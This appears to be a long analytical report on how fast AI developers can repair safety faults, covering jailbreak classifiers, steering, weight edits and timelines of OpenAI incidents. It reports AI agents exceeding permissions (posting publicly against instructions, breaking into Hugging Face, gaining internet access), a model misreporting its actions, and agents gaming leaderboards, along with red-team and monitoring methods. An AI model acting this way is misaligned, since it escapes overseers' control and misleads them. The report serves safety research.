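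In tests on three models, after the classifier received one example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, the success rate of further attempts fell by an average of 99.6% for the same kinds and 93.6% for modified versions. Training on variations of the examples contributed a lot to this result. With only the original examples, repeated many times, 12% of attempts across both categories still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variations.

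Such an update could be quick. With batches of 16 and five seconds per step, as in the earlier fine-tuning example, training on 6,000 variations takes about half an hour, plus some time for the harmless requests. But the developer has to notice the jailbreak first. Peng and colleagues assumed that a check would detect successful jailbreaks after the model had answered. They warn that rapid response may not be enough when a single answer can cause serious harm, and that it works better when misuse requires a long series of exchanges.

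Anthropic designed its later classifiers to cover a whole subject in advance. The company trains them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written set of rules for what to allow and block, so it can update them by changing the rules and generating new examples. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version raised the share of refused conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

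*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor, which checks each answer together with the request while the model is still writing. A simple probe first calculates a danger score from the main model's internal activity, which takes almost no extra compute because the model has already done most of the calculation. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the final decision combines both scores.

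The team paid people to look for ways past several versions of the system. They tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a flaw counted as high-risk if it produced detailed answers to more than five.

| System | Extra computation (older system = 100) | High-risk flaws found | Attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate checks of request and answer | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
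| One classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The newest system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model, assuming the older one still added about 24%. The gain in security is less certain. Testers found only one flaw in 198,000 attempts on the newest system. At the older system's rate they would have found three or four, so the difference could partly be luck.

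The probe reads the activity of one model, so a new version of the model will probably need a new probe. The classifiers also screen for dangerous content on specific subjects, so they might miss a model that exceeds its permissions during a long computer task, where each step can look ordinary.

### Steering internal activations

Many traits correspond roughly to a direction in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. To find this direction, researchers have the model answer the same questions with and without the trait, then subtract the average activations:

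d = average with the trait − average without it

While the model runs, the software can weaken the trait by changing the activations h to

h′ = h − αd

where α sets the strength. This takes no training and hardly any extra computation.

Persona vectors, introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as sycophancy. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a program can compute one from a plain description of the trait. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes experiments in which fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task made a model malicious in general by shifting its activations along an "evil" direction. Subtracting that direction suppressed the malicious behaviour.

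Constant steering affects every answer, including good ones. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a method that acts only when needed. They had models answer questions as themselves and as 275 different characters, such as a consultant or a ghost, and computed the direction from the average character to the normal assistant. Their method, activation capping, measures how far the activations point in this direction and raises the value if it falls below a limit τ:

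h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here v is the direction, scaled to length 1. If the limit is 5 and the measured value is 3, the formula adds 2v, which raises the value to 5. It leaves a value of 7 unchanged.

In models with 32 and 70 billion weights, capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a harmful character, without lowering scores on four tests of general ability. Lu and colleagues used these same tests to choose the best of many combinations of layers and limits, so the result probably looks somewhat better than it would on new tests. Without capping, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed.

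Steering typically fails by changing other behaviours as well. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured effects among 67 behaviours in three models and found that side effects were common. They were often asymmetric, so steering one behaviour could affect another without the reverse being true. The researchers could largely predict the effects from the unsteered model, which would help a developer decide what to test first.

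Ordinary ability tests can miss these effects. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering barely changed scores on two knowledge tests but made jailbreaks more successful. Too much steering can also make the text incoherent. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), steering reduced unwanted traits from between 4% and 34% of answers to under 6% in every case. The answers nearly always stayed coherent, but in one case coherence fell to 40%. The paper did not test this kind of steering on models fine-tuned to have the traits, which showed them in 89% to 100% of answers, so it is little evidence of whether steering can repair a severe fault.

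*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that steering directions from early checkpoints still worked in later ones, and even after post-training, so a developer could prepare directions for likely faults in advance. But *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows mathematically that steering and fine-tuning can change a model in different ways, so steering can't replace every training fix.

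### Editing the weights

A developer can also write a steering direction into the weights, so that the model needs no special software when it runs. To strengthen a behaviour, the edit changes each relevant weight matrix W to

W′ = W + a × ddᵀW

where d now has length 1. The term ddᵀW is the part of the matrix's output that lies along the direction d, so setting a to 0.5 makes that part 50% stronger. The edit itself is a quick calculation, but it can't create a behaviour the model doesn't already have.

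Other editing methods start from an example of a bad answer and change only the part of the network most involved in producing it. *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing* (2024) found that an edit based on a single example could also reduce other kinds of unsafe answers, with minor damage to general ability.

Later work was less encouraging. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (Dong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that some edited models scored as less toxic only because their text had become degenerate. A developer therefore can't rely on an automatic toxicity score and has to read the edited model's answers. Edits also worked less well when they targeted several unsafe behaviours together, and they succeeded only in some models and languages.

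Further training can undo much of an edit's effect. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, 2026) wrote steering into five models with 3 to 14 billion weights each, then trained them on ordinary data. An edit to how often the models refused requests lost 69% of its effect after supervised fine-tuning but only 2% after reinforcement learning. An edit that shortened answers lost 27% after fine-tuning and none after reinforcement learning. The two kinds of training used different data, so the results don't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves edits better. The edits lost more of their effect when the new data worked against them.

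The edit remained almost intact in the weights even when the behaviour returned. The models had apparently developed another way to produce the old behaviour. The developer therefore has to repeat the behavioural tests after every round of training, not just check that the edit is still there.

### Adding an old repair to new weights

Suppose a developer has repaired one checkpoint by fine-tuning, and a newer checkpoint has the same fault. Instead of repeating the fine-tuning, the developer can try

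repaired new weights = new weights + (repaired old weights − old weights)

Copying a repair from one checkpoint to another takes one subtraction and one addition per weight, and requires no data. The repair must already exist, and both checkpoints must have the same shape.

This can work when the new checkpoint's weights are close to the original's. Suppose a behaviour depends on the product of two weights, 2 and 1, and the repair raises the second to 1.5, so the product goes from 2 to 3. If the new checkpoint's weights are 2.1 and 1, adding the same 0.5 to the second gives a product of 3.15, close to the intended result. But a model trained separately might produce the original behaviour with weights of −2 and −1. Adding 0.5 to the second then gives −2 × −0.5 = 1, so the repair lowers the product instead of raising it.

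In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested the method on versions of Meta's Llama model with 8 billion weights. They took the changes post-training had made to the weights of Llama 3.0 and added them to the pretrained Llama 3.1. This raised Llama 3.1's score for following instructions from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Meta's own post-trained version. On difficult mathematics problems, the new model scored only 29.9%, compared with 50.3% for Meta's version and 28.8% for the post-trained Llama 3.0. The similarity to Llama 3.0's score suggests that the method carries over the gains from the old post-training but can't supply those that later post-training would have added.

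To see how distance matters, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned several checkpoints of an Olmo model with 7 billion weights on the same mathematics data. They then added each difference to the final checkpoint and measured its accuracy on school mathematics problems:

| Where the added difference came from | Accuracy of the final checkpoint |
|---|---|
| No difference added | 65.5% |
| Halfway through mid-training | 77.1% |
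| End of pretraining | 70.3% |
| Pretraining step 600,000 | 17.3% |
| Pretraining step 300,000 | 19.6% |
| Fine-tuning the final checkpoint directly | 75.5% |

The weight change from the nearest checkpoint worked as well as new fine-tuning, but the changes from the two earliest checkpoints destroyed most of the model's ability. Lin and colleagues suggest that transfer works best when the model doesn't perform badly anywhere on the straight line between the two sets of weights. As checkpoints diverge, the same weights take on different roles, and the old change no longer suits them.

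A difference therefore has a good chance of still working after a routine update or a rerun of the last part of training, but it would probably fail if the model were pretrained from new random weights. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) tries to make differences transfer between a wider range of models by first matching up the internal parts of the two models, again without retraining or extra data.

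Even a failed transfer can be a useful starting point. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned the model that had dropped to 17.3%, it reached 78.7%, compared with 75.5% from ordinary fine-tuning. *Heirloom* (2026) reports the opposite for small adapters that personalise a phone's language model. After the underlying model was updated, starting from the old adapter made retraining slightly worse. Training the new model to reproduce the old one's answers worked better and came within about one percentage point of the old accuracy. A developer could do the same with a repaired model, but that also requires a training run.

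All these results measure skills or personalisation, but several papers apply similar arithmetic to safety, usually to restore refusals that fine-tuning has weakened. *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (2024) adds a "safety vector", the difference between a safe and an unsafe version of a model, to the fine-tuned weights. The main difficulty is that this difference also contains changes unrelated to safety. *A safety realignment framework via subspace-oriented model fusion for large language models* (2024) therefore tries to identify the weights that matter for safety, while *LSSF* (2026) keeps only a few strong patterns in the difference, because the rest harms general performance. *EnchTable* (2025) also warns that the plain arithmetic can be unstable and generalises poorly. These cases are easier than moving to a new generation of models, because the fine-tuned model is usually still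 close to the original.

### Do quick fixes buy time or delay the real repair?

Quick fixes can protect users during the days or weeks that retraining takes, and give the developer time to find the cause and prepare good data. The argument against them is that they only hide the fault. Once complaints stop, retraining may seem less urgent, and the fault can reappear wherever the quick fix is not applied.

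The goblin case partly supports both views. OpenAI used the prompt instruction as a stopgap and also corrected the training by removing the reward that favoured creatures and filtering the data. But withdrawing the "Nerdy" personality helped only until the next model. GPT-5.5 never had that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and explains that a model's own outputs can end up in such data. A fault that a developer leaves in place could therefore spread to later models.

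The best evidence on classifiers is how much work it takes to get past them. Testers found four methods that worked on all eight questions against Anthropic's older system, taking an average of 27 hours for each. Nobody found such a method against the newest system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Paid testers found none against the version before it either, but experts outside the programme later succeeded with considerable effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues measured hours of effort, so their results don't show how many weeks or months a classifier would last in public use.

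Fixes inside the model can be short-lived too. Peng and colleagues note that people publicly broke representation rerouting, the training method behind circuit breaking, within hours of its release. Guo and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can also undo refusals. A separate classifier at least avoids the fine-tuning problem, because further training of the main model doesn't change the classifier's weights.

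Nobody seems to have measured whether companies with good outer layers retrain later than they otherwise would. On the available evidence, a maintained classifier is a reasonable longer-term defence against misuse of a model that a company runs itself. When the fault is in the model's behaviour, a prompt or steering fix is better seen as temporary. The developer can keep the fault visible by testing each new model with the quick fixes switched off and by excluding the faulty model's outputs from later training data.

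## How long have real safety fixes taken, and was training the slow part?

OpenAI's safety fixes seem to have the most published dates, but the company has not said how long the retraining took. The dates show how quickly it protected users and, in some cases, when a model returned to use. The table covers a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, an unnamed internal model built for long tasks, and GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release as planned.

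| | GPT-4o update | Long-running internal model | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| When OpenAI noticed the fault | by 27 April 2025, two days after full release | undisclosed, during limited use by staff | before release, by 28 September 2026 |
| First protection | new system prompt that night, rollback from 28 April | pause in access, date undisclosed | no October release |
| Diagnosis | still under way on 2 May | undisclosed | undisclosed |
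| New training | undisclosed | took place, length undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Evaluation | tests of new fixes under way on 29 April | new tests based on the failures, length undisclosed | undisclosed |
| Return to use | old version after about 24 hours of rollback, no date for a retrained one | several weeks before 20 July 2026 | still held back on 18 November 2026 |

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI took about five days to release the GPT-4o update, notice the fault and bring back the old version. The rollback needed no training but still took around 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. A retrained model would presumably have taken about as long to reach everyone, even if ready on Sunday night. By comparison, fine-tuning on 5,000 examples takes 26 minutes in the earlier example.

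Finding the cause took longer. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, that it was already testing new fixes and changing how it used feedback. In a second post three days later, it still had only an early assessment that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the main reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. Neither post gives a date for a retrained replacement.

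OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in a little under a year, or about one every ten weeks, each with new post-training. That pace is only a loose guide to how long such a replacement might have taken, because OpenAI may have worked on several updates at once or waited between them, and an urgent repair could be much faster than a routine update.

OpenAI also had a chance to avoid the repair. Before the launch, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it because the test scores were good and users in a small trial liked it. OpenAI now treats such behavioural problems as a possible reason to block a launch, which adds some work to every release but could prevent a more disruptive rollback.

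### The long-running internal model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) comes closest to describing a complete repair. The company had given some staff access to a model that can work on a problem by itself for very long periods, and found it doing things nobody had authorised. In one case, the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal message service, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions to post them publicly. OpenAI paused access because its existing tests had not covered such failures.

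OpenAI then built new tests from the failures it had seen. It also found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long rollouts, so it trained the model to remember them better. According to OpenAI, the retrained model stayed aligned for longer. Alongside the training, the company built a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

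Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. These replays mainly tested the monitoring, so they don't show how much the new training contributed. The model also may not face the same choice in a replay, because its actions vary from run to run.

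OpenAI restored access several weeks before 20 July 2026. About two months before that date, it had announced a mathematical result by the same model. If the pause began after the announcement, the new tests, training and monitoring took no more than about five or six weeks in total, but they could have taken longer if it began earlier. The published account doesn't show which kind of work held up the others.

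### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra before release. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report of 28 September 2026, says the model sometimes continued without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. However, it had become less likely to reduce its effort when a task got difficult.

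These two results may be connected. Mint reports that OpenAI had to weigh making the model more persistent against keeping it from unsafe or unauthorised actions. Training that makes a model ask for permission more often could also make it give up more easily. A developer might need several rounds of training to find an acceptable balance.

On 18 November, about seven weeks after the first reports, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) still named GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI had apparently not announced a retrained successor by then. Seven weeks is enough time for many fine-tuning runs and for several of the reinforcement learning runs in the earlier estimates. But OpenAI has not said whether it is retraining this model or putting the repair into a later one, so the seven weeks can't be counted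 as training time.

### Repairs that arrive with the next model

A developer can also leave the old model as it is and correct the fault in its successor. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' security skills. OpenAI later used the hardest tasks from that test to check whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while the newer GPT-6 Astra never did.

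OpenAI published this result on 1 September, less than two months after the incident. The company credits it to several long-running projects, from changes in pretraining to more careful grading during reinforcement learning. Some of that work probably began before the incident, so the time between the two dates doesn't show how long the repair took.

The improvement was also narrower than the first result suggests. Mint reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out another kind of unauthorised attack in simulations. A model can evidently score perfectly on a test built from one incident and still behave worse in a closely related situation.

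Waiting for the next model can also take longer than expected, because a correction may come too late for that model. For example, OpenAI's correction of the goblin habit came too late for GPT-5.5.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026 to secure its research systems, not to repair a particular model. These pauses show how long work around training can take, but they are weak evidence of how long a training run takes.

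The first followed the Hugging Face incident. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended its monitoring. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, until 28 August, and used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather evidence about how its models behaved.

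A pause like this can delay a repair, because a developer can't retrain a model on systems it has switched off. OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one before letting them resume, and a significant number were still paused on 18 August. It moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first, which should shorten the wait for an urgent fix.

The new monitoring also takes computation, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of that used by the model activity it covers. If a reinforcement learning run spends 85% of its time generating rollouts and the monitoring shares the same chips, the run takes about 17% longer. The developer can avoid most of this delay by adding chips.

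The second pause began after a research model in training (not GPT-6.1 Astra) gained limited internet access. The monitoring system raised an alarm after 15 minutes, Mint reports, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. It then halted training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

News reports disagree about the date of this incident, but it was probably 20 September. Mint gives that date, citing OpenAI's report of 25 September, and so does IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese article about the company's November post. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which also points to 20 September. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* gives 2 September, probably because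 "20" lost a digit.

During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents search its research systems for weaknesses, then repaired what they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company now blocks internet access while training its most advanced models. According to IT之家, OpenAI has also built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. All of this was security work, and none of the reports describes retraining the research model.

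### AI agents that look for the fix

Anthropic, another developer, offers a comparison from an experiment rather than a response to an incident. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports how well AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 repaired each of the ten faults. The table shows how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score the best method closed.

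| Fault | What the model does wrong | Weights | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 2 billion | 96% |
| Deception | says something it knows to be false when pressed | 2 billion | 82% |
| Prompt injection | follows instructions hidden in the data it processes | 2 billion | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | answers a harmful request in disguise | 3.8 billion | 67% |
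| Social bias | lets a person's demographic group determine what it writes | 7 billion | 60% |
| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 3.8 billion | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 3 billion | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 3 billion | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 7 billion | 39% |
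| Sycophancy | gives up a correct answer to agree with the user | 2 billion | 26% |

A typical search used about 75 hours of training on H200 chips. Running an agent cost roughly $4 an hour, so a full-length search by all five agents cost about $960, not including the chips.

For comparison, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for fixing seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours, or about 20 attempts at roughly three an hour. The comparison was uneven because the agents could see their scores and try again, while the people submitted an idea only once. Chen and colleagues therefore see the result as a case for dividing the work, with people choosing or building the tests, agents finding promising methods, and people refining those methods.

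Starting the agents from a human idea didn't improve their results. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that also reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help, so the general approach doesn't depend on one set of agents.

On all ten faults, the leading repair method also improved on the original model in a test the agents had never seen, and the chosen methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. However, when the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. A developer who trains against a single test built from an incident could make the same mistake.

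The agents also had to avoid side effects. The system rejected any method that clearly lowered the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions, but it didn't test other abilities. Repairing one fault can also make another worse, so for the trial on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues had the agents work on all ten faults together and rejected repairs that significantly worsened any of them. They also rejected repairs that made the model refuse more harmless requests or become more aware that it was being tested.

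The winning repair for Opus 4.8 used only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. At the pace of the earlier fine-tuning example, one pass over them would take 12.5 minutes, so training may have been a small part of the 60-hour search. Anthropic describes the repair as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure, but that procedure covers many more problems than the ten in the experiment.

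### If the fix is quick to find but slow to train

The agents could go through about 30 rounds in 48 hours because each training run was short. In the earlier example of asynchronous reinforcement learning, a run takes at least 22 hours. Thirty rounds at that speed would take almost four weeks, however quickly the agents came up with ideas.

Chen and colleagues expect this problem to grow. Some faults may appear only when a model works for days, and a developer may need many such runs to see them reliably. They worry that safety will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Their suggestions include training a model to forecast which repairs will work, stopping weak experiments early, and finding short tests that predict how a model behaves in long tasks.

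A developer could also search for the repair on a small model and train the frontier model only once or twice. If this works, it cuts the 30 long runs to two, which saves far more time than the two- or threefold speedups from better training systems. But the largest model in the transfer tests had 14 billion weights, and a repair that fails to transfer wastes a full training run. The agents also already needed more time for larger models. When Chen and colleagues set 12 agents to repair all ten faults together in models with 32 and 72 billion weights, each search lasted a week.

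Faster searching also makes the remaining work a larger share of the delay. Suppose a repair takes ten days to diagnose and design, two days to train and eight days to test. If agents cut diagnosis and design to one day, the total falls from 20 days to 11, and testing takes up almost three quarters of it. Doubling the training speed would then save only one more day.

### Why testing has its own minimum time

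Testing takes time partly because rare faults need many trials. If a model fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, a developer needs enough clean trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

For a rate of 1 in 1,000, this is about 3,000 trials. If the model fails once, the developer needs about 4,700 in total to support the same claim.

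Chips can run the trials in parallel but can't shorten a single one. The table assumes that each trial is a computer task that lasts four hours:

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time with 100 trials at once | Time with all trials at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 12 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 5 days | 4 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 50 days | 4 hours |

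If a fault appears only after three days of work, testing the fix takes at least three days, because a shorter test would miss the fault. In the case of the unauthorised public post, OpenAI says the model tried for an hour before it found a way to publish, so a test that ended after 30 minutes would have shown nothing wrong.

These figures also assume that the trials resemble real use. A model that passes 3,000 easy trials may still fail often in situations the trials left out. Even a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 may be too high, since a model given a million tasks a day could still fail at almost 1,000 of them.

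Tests that deliberately provoke the fault need far fewer trials. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 56% of the runs based on the Hugging Face incident. Ten such runs without a failure would be strong evidence that a repaired model had improved, because a model with the old failure rate would pass all ten less than once in 3,000 attempts. But ten clean runs would rule out only failure rates above about 26%, so the developer would still need a larger test before release.

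Every retrained model needs its own tests, and the more models a developer tests, the more likely it is that an unsafe one passes by chance. A model that fails once in 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer tests ten such models, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The developer should therefore retest any model that passes on new trials, which adds at least four hours in the example.

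Chen and colleagues found that automated researchers cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard. A developer under pressure to release a fix could fool itself in the same way, without intending to cheat, by rerunning a test after a disappointing result.

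### Reviews between stages

After the tests, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough. In its November account, OpenAI divides development into three stages: research in isolated systems, use by its own employees, and release to people outside the company. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company considers whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and what it can access. Its Safety Advisory Group may review the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

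OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The company asks for stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

A retrained model would presumably start again at the research stage and go through two reviews before public release. It is less clear whether a small fix to a model already in use needs both. A developer could save time by testing checkpoints while training continues, and by updating an existing safety case instead of writing a new one. But fine-tuning can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the fix, so it is hard to know in advance which parts of the old safety case still hold.

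Outside assessments can take much longer. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people working inside the company for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. At the pace of the Olmo run, pretraining on 15 trillion tokens would also take about four months.

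An assessment of that length covers much more than one repair, and a company could hardly justify waiting for it while a dangerous model was in use. But assessors who already have access to the models, the training records and the people who made them could probably check a retrained version much faster than a team starting with none of these.
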